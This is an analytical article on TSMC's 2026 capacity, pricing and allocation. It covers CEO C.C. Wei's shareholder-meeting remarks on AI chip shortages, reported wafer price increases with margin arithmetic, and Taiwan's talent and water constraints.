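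The choice of sites also shows how scarce land is in Taiwan. Wei said TSMC gives its newest node priority there because engineers ramping up a new process need to work closely with the research teams. N3 no longer requires that close work, and two of the three fabs are abroad.

In October Wei moved up the start in Arizona to the third quarter of 2027 and said Tainan was on schedule. He also announced another N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is only 15 to 21 months after the announcement, so TSMC had probably already prepared the site, or even begun construction.

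### More wafers from existing fabs

In April Wei listed several ways to raise output before the new fabs open. The most direct is to turn N5 lines in Tainan into N3 lines. Many of the machines can serve both nodes, so TSMC needs to add or replace only some of them, in an existing clean room. But the company gives up N5 wafers, which it also needs for AI chips. N3 wafers also take longer to make. If each one needs a third more time on the lithography machines, which is again an assumption, equipment that made 100 N5 wafers will make 75 N3 wafers.

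TSMC also shares capacity among its N7, N5 and N3 fabs. A leading-edge chip has many layers, and only some of them need the newest machines. When an N3 fab runs short of machines for an easier step, TSMC can run that step in an N7 fab, which has had more spare capacity since the 2023 slump. This relieves particular bottlenecks but cannot replace missing EUV capacity.

The third source of wafers is higher productivity, which means faster processing, less time lost to maintenance and fewer spoiled wafers. ASML sells upgrades for this purpose. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said many are software and need little machine time, as quoted by the investor newsletter expansestocks. One upgrade brings NXE:3600 machines up to the standard of the NXE:3800. ASML rates the older model at 160 wafers an hour and the newer one at 220, so the upgrade could raise a single machine's output by more than a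 third. A fab gains that much only if lithography was limiting the whole line, and another step usually becomes the bottleneck first.

Smaller measures include closing two old fabs, which process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, and using the space to support leading-edge products. TSMC also sends some packaging work to outside companies. It is building a pilot line for CoPoS, a packaging method that replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less area around large packages. Wei expected CoPoS production to start a couple of years later, too late to help in 2026 or 2027.

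TSMC can get more use out of the same number of wafers by dividing them well between accelerators and CPUs, because an accelerator is of little use in a server without a CPU. Wei insisted in April that TSMC did not "play favorites", and said in July that it was working with customers to keep the supply of the two chips in balance.

TSMC has not published how many wafers these measures add, but its revenue gives an upper limit. The figures below are approximate because they are each node's share of wafer revenue multiplied by total revenue.

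| Revenue (US$ billion) | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer | 9.0 | 15.4 | +72% |
| 5-nanometer | 12.9 | 13.1 | +1% |
| 7-nanometer | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0% |

No new N3 fab opened in those six months, so the existing ones produced all of the increase. Some of it would have come anyway, from machines TSMC had ordered long before and from N3 wafers still unfinished in the first quarter. Higher prices may also have contributed, but even if the price of an N3 wafer had risen by 10%, the number sold would have grown by about 56%. Surprisingly, 5-nanometer revenue did not fall while TSMC was converting N5 lines. Either the conversions were small, or higher productivity, help from N7 fabs and higher prices made up for the lost machines.

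TSMC's forecasts give a second estimate, for the whole company. In January Wei expected revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026, and by October he expected about 44%. The difference is roughly $17 billion, or 11% more revenue than he first expected. TSMC could not have built a fab in that time to earn the extra revenue. Part of the difference must reflect higher prices, a shift toward more expensive products and a cautious first forecast, so the unplanned increase in wafer output was probably well under 11%.

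That is a large gain for a company whose leading-edge fabs were already nearly full, and it came much sooner than new fabs could have delivered it. But TSMC can convert an N5 line only once, and each productivity improvement leaves less room for the next. The extra wafers also did not close the gap between demand and supply, which Wei said in July was still "so big" that TSMC was trying to speed up its new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

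## What Wei said at the shareholders' meeting on 4 June 2026

TSMC held its annual shareholders' meeting at a hotel in Hsinchu on Thursday, 4 June, seven weeks after its April earnings call. Executives from Nvidia, Intel and many other chip companies were in Taiwan that week for Computex, a computer trade show. Interest in TSMC was unusually high among ordinary savers. The company had more than 2.6 million shareholders, up from 1.8 million a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese magazine Money Weekly.

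The meeting lasted three hours. Wei read a prepared address, took questions from shareholders and then spoke to reporters outside the meeting. He warned about supply while answering a shareholder, and gave most of his explanation at the press conference. Many news stories did not distinguish between these occasions, which makes the warning look more like a planned announcement than it was.

### The prepared address

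Wei began with the share price, which had closed at NT$2,425 the day before, up 155% from NT$950 on the day of the 2025 meeting. The annual dividend had risen from NT$18 to at least NT$24 a share, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%* (2026).

Wei said he expected more growth because AI models were spreading across "consumer, enterprise and sovereign AI applications", which raised demand for computing power and so for advanced chips (Lee, 2026, *TSMC boss upbeat on outlook*). Consumer applications include chatbots. Enterprise AI is what companies use in their own work, and TSMC counted itself among these companies in its letter to shareholders. "Sovereign AI" means AI systems that governments build or pay for and control themselves. In the same letter, TSMC described government demand as still emerging. Wei did not say how much each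 group contributed to demand.

三立新聞網's *【台積股東會】2026年營收 魏哲家喊出這數字* (2026) reported at 9:32 that morning that Wei expected revenue to grow by more than 30% in 2026 in US dollar terms, and that he pointed to AI agents as a cause. While a chatbot may answer a question in one go, an agent has to plan a task, use other software, check the result and often try again, and it processes more tokens at every step.

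Reporters who covered the address quoted no supply warning from it. TSMC (2026) did not mention one in its press release that day either. The release covered the approval of the 2025 accounts and some changes to the articles of incorporation.

### "It will take a long time"

Shareholders asked about prices, Intel and Samsung, Taiwan's low birth rate and the fabs in Arizona. One asked when TSMC's capital spending would level off. "Honestly, I don't know," Wei said, adding that he saw no reason to slow down. Herald Business, a Korean newspaper, reported that he based his confidence in the next few years on forecasts of demand from customers and end users. These are probably the best forecasts TSMC can get, but customers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need, as some did in 2021.

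English-language coverage gave Wei's headline remark in two versions with different meanings. Wu (2026), in the Bloomberg story *TSMC CEO warns chip supply won’t meet AI-fuelled demand for years*, quoted Wei as saying, "It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand." The story began with a broader paraphrase, that TSMC's global supply would fall short of AI demand "for years to come". Cabili (2026), in the Quartz article *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years*, used the same English quotation word for word. She also credited Bloomberg and Reuters for other remarks, so her article is probably not independent evidence of what Wei said.

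Reuters reported the "very long time" more narrowly, as the time Wei expected TSMC to need before its fabs in the United States could fully supply American customers. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried the report.

Two Taiwanese reports help explain the difference. At 10:06, during the meeting, 三立新聞網 reported that a shareholder had asked when capacity in Arizona would be sufficient. Wei replied that it would take "a very long time" (要很久的時間) and that production would remain concentrated in Taiwan. The word for "very" (很) often adds little emphasis in everyday Mandarin, so "a long time" is also a fair translation.

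The other account is Zhang (2026), *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Addresses US Fab Progress, Competition, and More*, a translated story from Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA). Zhang wrote that Wei gave the answer when asked when TSMC could meet customer demand, but did not mention a place in the question. In the story, the answer comes directly after remarks about Arizona and about Taiwan remaining the largest production base, and 三立新聞網 connected it with the same two subjects. These stories probably all describe the same exchange, and the question was most likely about Arizona.

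If so, the answer by itself shows less about the AI shortage than the headlines suggested. North American customers brought in 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. To supply all of them from American fabs, TSMC would have to move most of its production across the Pacific, which would take a very long time even if it had plenty of capacity in Taiwan.

The broader claim still holds, because Wei repeated it after the meeting. "Customer demand is so high, and we can only support so much," he told reporters, according to The Standard. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026), a Taipei Times report, quoted him as saying that demand had "outstripped what we can supply". In the same remark he called supply "a little bit tight", much milder wording than anything in the headlines.

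None of these reports quotes Wei giving a number of years. "For years" was the journalists' wording, although it is consistent with what he had told analysts. In January he said he hoped the gap between supply and demand would be narrow in 2028 and 2029. His April figures implied that a fab started that month would reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

Wei had already said at the 2025 meeting that "AI demand far exceeds supply", according to TechSoda's *TSMC Chairman Gives Optimistic Outlook Amid Global Uncertainty*. He said the same a year later, after TSMC had raised its spending and found ways to get more wafers out of its existing fabs.

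### Shortages along the supply chain

At the press conference, Wei said the problem extended far beyond TSMC. AI data centers need processors, memory, packaging, testing, cooling and electricity, and he said the companies supplying them had been unprepared for such fast growth. Wang quoted him as saying, "Restrictions are everywhere." FTV News' *TSMC CEO optimistic about future Growth, as revenue hits NT$3.8T* (2026) reports that Wei also spoke of once complaining to Jensen Huang that someone so clever should have told him the AI boom was coming. Wei said Huang answered that he had not known either.

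According to Wang, Wei said that TSMC was short of machines for making advanced chips, and that the machine makers blamed a lack of components from their own suppliers. This was a change of tone from April, when he had been "very happy" with his equipment suppliers. Wei did not name the machines or say that any fab would open late because of the shortage.

One missing component can hold up a lot of output. An EUV lithography machine has around 100,000 parts, and ASML cannot deliver it until every part has arrived. To produce more chips, the industry therefore needs more capacity at suppliers two or three steps up the supply chain from TSMC. Many of these are small firms that may be reluctant to expand for a boom that could end.

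Wei told shareholders that TSMC had bought some of ASML's newest high-NA machines for research but that they were still too expensive for production. The Standard put their price at up to $400 million each. These machines are not a factor in the shortage, because TSMC's current nodes do not need them.

Wei said TSMC was doing its best not to become a bottleneck, but in January he had told analysts that the cloud companies he consulted said TSMC's chips were already holding them back. Shortages of memory and of data centers with enough power also limit what TSMC can achieve alone. If it doubled its output of processors tomorrow, many of them would have to wait for one or the other.

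### Would the pain last three years?

Wei also said that supply and demand would eventually come into balance. Wang quoted him as saying, "They do not want to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year." In the translation of Zhang's story, he said that "it won't be painful for three consecutive years". Wang's version describes what companies want, while Zhang's is close to a forecast. The difference matters because this remark is the closest Wei came that day to saying how long the shortage would last.

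It is also unclear which shortage Wei meant. In Wang's report, the remark follows an example of PC makers coping with the memory shortage by putting less memory in each computer and lowering other specifications. Zhang's report places it after a mention of bottlenecks across the AI industry and describes Wei as speaking about suppliers and buyers in general. Wang quotes Wei as referring to "the supply chain", so he was probably talking about the whole chain, with memory as his example.

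The timing fits memory better than AI chips. TSMC's customers had been short of CoWoS packaging since mid-2023, so by June 2026, about three years later, a promise that the pain would end before a third year would have come too late. Leading-edge wafers became very tight only in 2025. Their third year of shortage would be 2027, when TSMC's first additional N3 fabs are only starting production. Neither date supports reading the remark as a forecast that TSMC would catch up with demand within three years.

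The remark is consistent with the warning, because a market can balance without much new supply. When PC makers use less memory, demand falls to match the existing supply. The same could happen with TSMC's wafers if phone makers put off moving to a newer node, or if cloud companies ran short of money or electricity for their data centers. Some customers would then have given up chips they wanted. Wei's answer about "a long time" was about when TSMC could make enough for everyone, which is harder to achieve.

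### The 2025 accounts

The shareholders approved accounts showing record revenue and profit. The 2024 figures in the table come from the release TSMC issued after the previous year's meeting. Net profit margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes, is calculated from the other figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (NT$ billion) | 2,894.3 | 3,809.1 | +31.6% |
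| Net income (NT$ billion) | 1,173.3 | 1,717.9 | +46.4% |
| Earnings per share (NT$) | 45.25 | 66.25 | +46.4% |
| Net profit margin | 40.5% | 45.1% | +4.6 points |

In US dollars, revenue grew by 35.9%. Most of TSMC's customers pay in US dollars, and the Taiwan dollar was on average about 3% stronger in 2025, so each US dollar of sales converted to fewer Taiwan dollars in the accounts. TSMC's forecast of more than 30% growth in 2026 is also in US dollars, so the comparable figure for 2025 is 35.9%.

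Wei first gave that forecast in April and repeated it in June. By then, TSMC needed little further growth to meet it. Growth of 30% would take 2026 revenue to about $159 billion. TSMC had taken in $35.9 billion in the first quarter and expected $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion in the second. That left about $83.5 billion for the second half, or just under $42 billion a quarter, which was about 5% above the middle of the second-quarter range.

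### How TSMC can be short of capacity and still grow

A shortage means that customers want more than TSMC can make. It does not mean that TSMC makes the same amount every year. Suppose that it sells 100 wafers in one year while customers want 130, and that demand and output both grow the next year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers customers want | 130 | 170 | +31% |
| Wafers TSMC sells | 100 | 120 | +20% |
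| Unfilled demand | 30 | 50 | +67% |
| Revenue per wafer | 1.00 | 1.10 | +10% |
| Revenue | 100 | 132 | +32% |

In this invented example, selling twenty more wafers at a higher average price raises revenue by almost a third, even as the shortage gets worse. The unfilled orders also make growth more dependable, because TSMC has a buyer waiting for each additional wafer. Wu likewise wrote that the shortfall would sustain TSMC's revenue growth.

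TSMC is making more wafers in 2026 largely because of decisions it made years earlier. For example, it started building its N2 fabs well before the 2026 orders arrived. N2 revenue rose from almost nothing in the first quarter of 2026 to about $3.7 billion in the third, accounting for roughly a third of TSMC's revenue growth between those quarters. Nearly all the rest came from extra N3 output at existing fabs.

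Revenue per wafer rises even without a price increase, as it did in 2023, because more expensive nodes make up a growing share of sales. Nodes of 7 nanometers and below provided 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, up from 69% in 2024. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both years, sales from those nodes grew by about 46% in dollars, and sales from older nodes by about 14%. Customers who buy AI processors often pay TSMC to package them too, which adds revenue.

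### The share price on 4 June

TSMC's shares fell just over 1% in Taipei that day, to around NT$2,400. Wu linked the fall to a disappointing outlook from Broadcom, one of TSMC's largest AI customers. The Standard noted that the fall was in line with Taiwan's main share index, though the two usually move together because TSMC makes up so much of the index.

Other markets are a better comparison. US shares had already fallen from record highs overnight as tension rose in the Middle East, according to CNA, and Taiwan's index was down more than 500 points in early trading. It later fell by more than 600 points, to below 46,000. By the end of the day, share prices had fallen across Asia, which CNA attributed to growing doubts about AI stocks, and Japan's Nikkei had lost nearly 1,000 points. Institutional investors sold a net NT$93.2 billion of Taiwanese shares.

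TSMC's US-listed shares were about 2% lower before the market opened, as chip stocks fell broadly, according to Star-Telegram's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals*. There is little sign in this that investors were reacting to Wei. He had told them that TSMC had more orders than it could fill, which they already knew, and had repeated a forecast from April.

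## What Wei promised on prices, and what prices did

TSMC had more orders than it could fill, and a shareholder at the June meeting asked whether it could charge more. Wei said he would "like to do that", according to The Standard, but he ruled out the abrupt increases that some memory makers had imposed. He told reporters afterwards that he envied those companies' gross margins of 80%, "but I would never do that".

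### What he ruled out

Wei ruled out sudden, steep price increases, but he did not promise never to raise prices. Nikkei Asia's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*, which has the fullest English version of his remarks, quotes him rejecting "all of a sudden 400% hikes in the short term" and reports him saying that customers' trust mattered more. Central News Agency's *TSMC's Wei* (2026) reported that he would not suddenly raise prices by four times, and kept the word "suddenly" in its headline. On its own, the second quotation sounds like a promise never to raise prices, and some coverage came close to treating it as one. TheStreet, a financial news site, opened a story carried by the Miami Herald by noting that TSMC could be squeezing its customers and that Wei had said he wouldn't, and later wrote of his "steady pricing".

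The 400% figure is ambiguous because the Chinese phrase in the agency's original story, 漲價4倍, can mean that a price rose by 400%, to five times its old level, or by 300%, to four times. Huang said "fourfold, fivefold" in an interview with the BBC, and Wei said "4x or 5x" in July. Both men were describing what memory makers had done, and neither set a ceiling for TSMC. In the BBC interview, Huang also said that inflation was pushing up TSMC's costs, and BBC News (2026) noted that he did not rule out price rises.

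Wei also told shareholders that customers were partners but that TSMC still had to make money. According to Money Weekly, he then swept his hand upwards to show how memory prices had risen, said such jumps could not last, and added that he wasn't criticizing anyone.

Wei had already described this policy on TSMC's April call. When Bruce Lu asked whether the company's profits fully reflected its value, Wei replied that "we don't change our pricing dramatically". His June promise was easy to keep because it left TSMC free to raise prices every year, on every node, as long as it did not do so suddenly and steeply.

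### How memory prices rose

Prices of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, rose about 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to the trackers TheStreet cited. Culpan's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* put the increases at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron at 65% to 90% for the first quarter alone. Two quarterly increases of 90% would make a price 3.6 times as high, so "fourfold" was not much of an exaggeration. On the spot market, where buyers pay the day's price, some common DRAM chips had already roughly quadrupled in price in the last four months of 2025.

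Memory makers can do this because one company's standard DRAM chips can usually replace another's. Buyers commonly renegotiate contracts every quarter, and the price rises or falls to whatever the most desperate of them will pay. The AI boom also cut the supply of ordinary memory, because all three makers moved production lines to HBM, which earns several times more per wafer.

Prices can fall just as fast. In 2023, when memory was plentiful, all three companies lost money on it, while TSMC still had a gross margin of 54.4%. An 80% margin in a good year partly pays for years like that one. TSMC gives up some profit in a boom but keeps more in a slump, which may be what Wei meant when he said sudden jumps could not last.

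### The arithmetic of an 80% margin

TSMC's gross margin in the first quarter of 2026, the last one reported before the meeting, was 66.2%. Making $100 worth of chips therefore cost it $33.80. If prices rise by a fraction *r* and costs stay the same, the new margin is:

gross margin = 1 − 0.338 / (1 + r)

| Price increase | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| None | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.8% |
| 10% | 69.3% |
| 15% | 70.6% |
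| 25% | 73.0% |
| 69% | 80.0% |
| 300% (four times the price) | 91.6% |

TSMC would have to raise prices by 69% to lift its gross margin from 66.2% to 80% and close the gap with the memory makers. That increase would double its gross profit on each wafer. On first-quarter revenue of $35.9 billion, it would have brought in almost $25 billion more in three months, assuming customers bought just as much.

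In July, Wei told analysts he was "really jealous" of a memory company's 86% gross margin, a higher figure than the one he had envied earlier. He then reversed the digits and said he would be happy with 68%. TSMC had just reported 67.7%. It would have had to raise prices by about 140% to lift its first-quarter margin to 86%.

TSMC's costs are also rising. On its July call, Huang said that the fast ramp of N2 would reduce the margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year. At 3.5 points, the cost of $100 worth of chips would rise from $33.80 to $37.30, and TSMC would need to charge about 10% more to restore its 66.2% margin. New fabs abroad reduce the margin by another two to three points, and Wei said TSMC was now buying its machines at an "inflation price". A price increase of 5% to 10% could therefore do little more than cover higher costs. The N2 effect should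 fade as the node matures, but customers can't count on prices coming down again when it does.

### Reported price rises, 2025 to 2027

TSMC does not publish its prices. Nearly everything the public knows about them comes from unnamed people at the company, its customers and its suppliers.

Press reports described regular increases well before June. SemiMedia's *TSMC to raise sub-5nm wafer prices by up to 10% in 2026* reported in November 2025 that wafers on nodes below 5 nanometers would cost 8% to 10% more in 2026. Mishra's *TSMC to Raise Advanced Chip Prices 3%-10% From 2026* gave a wider range, starting on 1 January, and said TSMC had told customers to expect yearly increases through 2029. The phone site PhoneArena relayed a report that MediaTek was paying 24% more and Qualcomm 16% more for N3P, a newer version of N3. It was unclear which price these increases were measured against. If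 it was the price of an earlier version of N3, part of the increase paid for a better process.

The largest price increase reported for 2026 is up to 15% on 3-nanometer wafers in the second half of the year. TechNode (2026) reported it on 12 June, eight days after Wei's promise, citing supply chain sources. But TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) had reported the same figure on 27 May, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Both articles also say that TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometer wafers a month, so they probably draw on a single report. If that report was right, TSMC was already planning the increase when Wei made his promise and did not decide on it afterward.

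Culpan, a journalist in Taipei, reported later in June that TSMC was raising prices on every node from 7 nanometers down, which bring in about three-quarters of its wafer revenue. His sources told him that some customers were already paying more. They gave conflicting figures for the increases, most of them between 5% and 10%. The sources also said that senior managers had been telling sales staff since early in the year to find ways to charge more, because they had watched memory makers raise prices and wanted to do the same. This effort to charge more fits poorly with Wei's talk of partnership, though the reported increases are far smaller than those for memory.

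Culpan estimated that an average price increase of 5% in the second half could add two percentage points or more to the full-year gross margin. This looks too high. On his figures, the increase would apply to about $70 billion of sales and bring in $3.5 billion, roughly 2% of the year's revenue. By the formula above, that would add only about 0.7 points to the margin.

In July, Taiwanese media reported that several chip designers had received notices of higher 2027 prices for older nodes, according to TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026). A week later, Nikkei Asia reported base increases of 5% to 10% from the start of 2027, depending on the customer and product, after negotiations in June and July. The report, summarized in The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*, attributed the increases to the cost of materials,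 machines and fabs abroad. 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*, added that TSMC was considering raising prices in steps to spare customers a single large increase.

The table combines the lowest and highest of these figures for a 3-nanometer wafer. For the second half of 2026, the low figure is Culpan's and the high one is from Commercial Times.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 3% | 10% |
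| Second half of 2026 | 5% | 15% |
| January 2027 | 5% | 10% |
| All three combined | 14% | 39% |

Even the high case, a 39% price increase in just over a year, is only a little more than half the increase TSMC would need for an 80% margin at constant costs. It is still steep for a customer who understood "steady pricing" to mean that prices would stay the same.

In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* reported that chip designers expected wafer prices to rise by 10% to more than 20% in 2027. That range covers other foundries as well as TSMC. The research firm TrendForce forecast increases of 5% to 20% across the industry, with the sharpest on 8-inch wafers, which foundries use for older and simpler chips.

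TSMC has neither confirmed nor denied any of this, as TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes* noted in July. It usually replies that it does not comment on prices and that its pricing is "strategic, not opportunistic". Culpan took this as a tacit admission, but the company would presumably give the same answer if the reports were wrong. The statements on record are vaguer. Wei would like to charge more, Huang has not ruled it out, and in October Wei said that prices would depend on the technology and where the chips are made, according to SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

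### Prices in TSMC's accounts

TSMC's accounts provide a rough check that does not rely on unnamed sources. Revenue per wafer rose from about $4,970 in 2022 to $5,770 in 2023. Based on shipments of 12.9 million wafers in 2024 and about 15 million in 2025, it then rose to roughly $7,000 and $8,100. This increase of more than 60% in three years might look as if TSMC had done what Wei said it would never do.

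But TSMC's gross margin was about 60% in both 2022 and 2025. If it had simply charged 60% more for the same wafers, the margin would have risen to around 75%. The average wafer's cost must therefore have risen about as fast as its price, mainly because of the shift to newer nodes and the growth of packaging. List prices may well have gone up too, but they can't explain most of the change.

*TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) found that the average selling price of a wafer in the second quarter of 2026 was lower than analysts had expected, while shipments were 4.8% higher than expected. It concluded that volume lifted TSMC's profit more than price did. This fits reports that most of the 2026 price increases were due in the second half of the year.

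The third-quarter margin of 66.4% limits how much prices can have risen by then. Adding back the three to four points that Huang expected to lose to N2 gives about 70%. If nothing else had changed since the first quarter, reaching that margin would have required a price increase of 10% to 14%. Fuller fabs and cost savings must account for some of the improvement, so the real increase was probably smaller, unless other costs were rising quickly.

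Revenue from 5- and 7-nanometer chips hardly changed between the first and third quarters. If customers were already paying 5% to 10% more for them, as Culpan's sources suggested, TSMC must have sold roughly 4% to 9% fewer of these wafers. That is possible, because TSMC was converting N5 lines to N3, but revenue alone is not enough to tell whether prices rose.

### Why charge less than customers would pay?

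Wei's explanation is that TSMC and its customers have to deal with each other repeatedly. A chip designer commits to a node years before production starts, and Wei said in July that it takes about five years to get from the first tests to full output. He repeated a customer's remark that choosing a foundry is not like buying milk at 7-Eleven, where anyone who dislikes one brand can go to the next store.

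Customers with finished designs can't leave quickly, so TSMC could charge them far more this year. But they would remember it when they chose a foundry for their next product. A reputation for not exploiting customers who are stuck makes it safer for others to commit to TSMC, and that may be worth more than a few quarters of extra profit.

High prices would also help TSMC's rivals. Suppose a competitor spends twice as much as TSMC to make an equivalent wafer. At TSMC's present prices, it would earn a gross margin of about 32%, which leaves little for research and new fabs. If TSMC raised its prices by 69% to reach an 80% margin, the competitor could match them and earn 60%. Large customers could also help pay for an alternative. The gadget site Beebom reported that Qualcomm was considering Samsung for a phone chip and that Apple had signed a preliminary deal with Intel, though TSMC's capacity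 shortage already gave both companies reason to look elsewhere.

Some customers might not survive a large price increase. Wei told analysts in July that he did not want to squeeze customers out of the market. Makers of phones and PCs were already paying much more for memory, and the chip designers in TechSpot's article could lose four to five percentage points of gross margin if they had to absorb the increases planned for 2027. Some of the designers said they would drop products instead. TSMC needs these companies in case AI orders fall.

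Law and politics probably also matter, although Wei and Huang did not mention them when they explained TSMC's prices to analysts. American antitrust law generally allows a monopolist to charge high prices if it acquired its position legally. European Union law forbids dominant companies to impose unfair prices, and Taiwan's Fair Trade Act has a similar rule for monopolies. Cases about high prices alone are rare. Political pressure is the more practical risk, because a sharp price increase would give TSMC's American customers a good reason to ask Washington for tariffs on TSMC or subsidies for Intel.

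### The case that TSMC charges too little

Several analysts think TSMC is too generous on price. In July Hariharan argued that a leading-edge foundry should be more profitable than a memory maker in the long run because it has fewer competitors. He also thought customers would have a harder time complaining about TSMC's margin now that other chipmakers were earning more. In April Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research had asked whether the extraordinary profits elsewhere in the AI supply chain had changed management's thinking. Huang said only that TSMC reviewed its targets continually. Its long-term target was still a gross margin of 56% or higher, well below what it was already earning.

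On this view, the profit TSMC declines to take goes to Nvidia, which keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit. If an N3 wafer costs $20,000 and yields the 22 accelerators of the earlier example, each of which sells for $30,000, the processor wafer costs about $910 per accelerator, or 3% of the selling price. Raising the wafer price by 69% would add around $630, or about 2% of the selling price. Nvidia could pay this out of its own margin or pass it on, and a cloud company seems unlikely to cancel an order over it. Packaging and memory cost extra, but AI customers could still pay TSMC a good deal more.

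Higher prices could not increase the supply of chips soon. TSMC ended June with $110 billion in cash and marketable securities, so a lack of money was not keeping it from building faster. Until new fabs open, a price increase would mostly move profit from Nvidia and the cloud companies to TSMC's shareholders.

Higher prices would reduce the shortage by making some buyers give up. When Wei says that demand exceeds supply, he means demand at TSMC's prices. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said in July that analysts assumed demand for the newest nodes was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked if the gap was even larger. Wei would say only that it was "very big". If demand is 40% above supply, and orders fall by 5% each time the price rises by 10%, TSMC would have to raise prices by about 87% to bring demand down to what it can make. If buyers of AI chips are less sensitive to price than that, the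 increase would have to be larger still. The reported increases of 5% to 10% a year cannot close such a gap, so TSMC has to choose who gets the wafers.

### Sharing out the wafers

The sharing starts years in advance, when customers show TSMC their product plans and forecast how many wafers they will need. TSMC adds up the forecasts and compares the total with its own estimate of the market, and the two don't match. Wei said in July that he believed every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three chip designers each hope to win the same data center contract, all three may honestly ask for enough wafers to fill it, and at least two of them will be wrong. TSMC has to guess which forecasts to trust, and Wei admitted that its judgment "might not be correct".

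Wei said that TSMC checks the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings, locations and server racks, to make sure that its chips don't end up in storage. TechSpot relayed a report by the Chinese site Kuai Keji that TSMC now considers construction progress when it allocates capacity. Wei did not say that customers with unfinished buildings get fewer wafers.

The Kuai Keji report, which relied on industry sources, also said that TSMC sets a credit limit for each customer, based on its balance sheet, past defaults and business outlook, and requires cash for any part of an order above that limit. This protects TSMC from making expensive chips for a company that then fails to pay, which is a risk when young AI companies are ordering on borrowed money. It also favors rich customers over promising ones. TSMC took advance payments during the pandemic shortage too, when customers paid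 deposits to secure capacity.

Wei's statement in April that TSMC did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" is hard to test, because the company has not published its rules for allocating supply. It can't mean that every customer gets an equal share. If Nvidia was client A in both years, its payments to TSMC rose from about NT$347 billion in 2024 to NT$727 billion in 2025, an increase equal to roughly two-fifths of TSMC's revenue growth. This could still be fair if TSMC fills a similar proportion of everyone's orders, but then the customers with the biggest forecasts gain the most, including those who ask for more than they need.

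Customers also lobby in person. Jensen Huang had dinner with TSMC executives in Taiwan on 26 May, and reporters asked Wei if he could meet Nvidia's needs. According to TrendForce, he said, "We're already working very hard," and mimed zipping his mouth shut.

From 2027, price may help decide who gets capacity after all. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they originally ordered will pay another 10% to 15% on top of the base increase. At the highest rates, a customer who orders 100 wafers and later asks for 20 more would pay 10% more than in 2026 for the first 100 and 25% more for the other 20, an average increase of 12.5%. TSMC would earn more from the customers in the greatest hurry without a shock to everyone else, and fewer customers would ask for extra wafers just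 in case. But customers would also have a new reason to overstate their needs in the original order, when wafers are cheaper, which would inflate the total demand Wei has to add up.

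## Talent and water in Taiwan: the warning of 12 June 2026

Eight days after the shareholders' meeting, Wei spoke at a groundbreaking ceremony in Pingtung, a largely rural county at the southern end of Taiwan. He had planned to be in the United States but came at the invitation of President Lai Ching-te, according to FTV News' *Pingtung Science Park breaks ground on chip supply chain zone* (2026). TSMC had planned a 28-hectare zone there for its suppliers, not a fab. Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung breaks ground on Taiwan's 1st semiconductor supply chain park* (2026) described the zone as the first of its kind in Taiwan.

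It was raining hard, and Wei said he was happy about it. "Just last month, I was still wondering: What should we do about water?" he said (Blanchard, 2026, *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan*, Reuters). He had wondered whether TSMC would need to start using water trucks. Lai had just told him of a plan to connect Taiwan's reservoirs, and Wei said he would then no longer need to talk about shortages of land, water or electricity. But he said "what we still lack most is talent".

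The word "most" comes from Reuters. In the summary of its Chinese report, Central News Agency reported only that Wei said talent was still short (還是缺人才). In that version, talent is the shortage that would remain if the government kept its promises on the others, but the shortages aren't ranked.

The occasion may also have influenced what Wei said. He was sharing a stage with a president who had promised him water and power, so complaining about either would have been awkward. He had come to ask for talent. *TSMC Chairman Reveals President's Grand Plan* (Li, 2026) reports that Wei wanted the county government to increase Pingtung's population and its capacity to educate people, so that enough young people could work for TSMC and its suppliers.

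### The five shortages

Taiwanese executives have complained for years about the "five shortages" of water, power, labour, land and talent. The Chinese National Federation of Industries, a business lobby, popularised the phrase in 2015, before the AI boom. "Labour" means factory operators, technicians and construction workers, while "talent" means engineers and researchers.

Putting talent first is reasonable because the government can lay a water pipe or rezone farmland within a few years, while a process engineer usually needs a master's degree and then several years in a fab. TSMC also needs its most experienced people in several places at once, because it is ramping up N2 in both Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, developing A16 and A14, and starting up new fabs abroad that need engineers from Taiwan.

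The Pingtung zone will add to the demand for workers. 三立新聞網 reported that it should create 5,400 jobs. TSMC's whole workforce grew by only about 6,500 in 2025, so its suppliers will need a lot of workers in a county that many young people leave to find jobs.

### Births and engineers

Wei had raised the subject at the shareholders' meeting on 4 June. He said he feared that Taiwan's low birth rate would eventually leave it with too few engineers and technicians, according to CNA's *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Warns of Engineer Shortage* (2026). He said that TSMC's employees had children at five times the national rate, but that there would not be enough of these "TSMC babies" even if more of them joined the company. Society also needed people to work in restaurants, he said.

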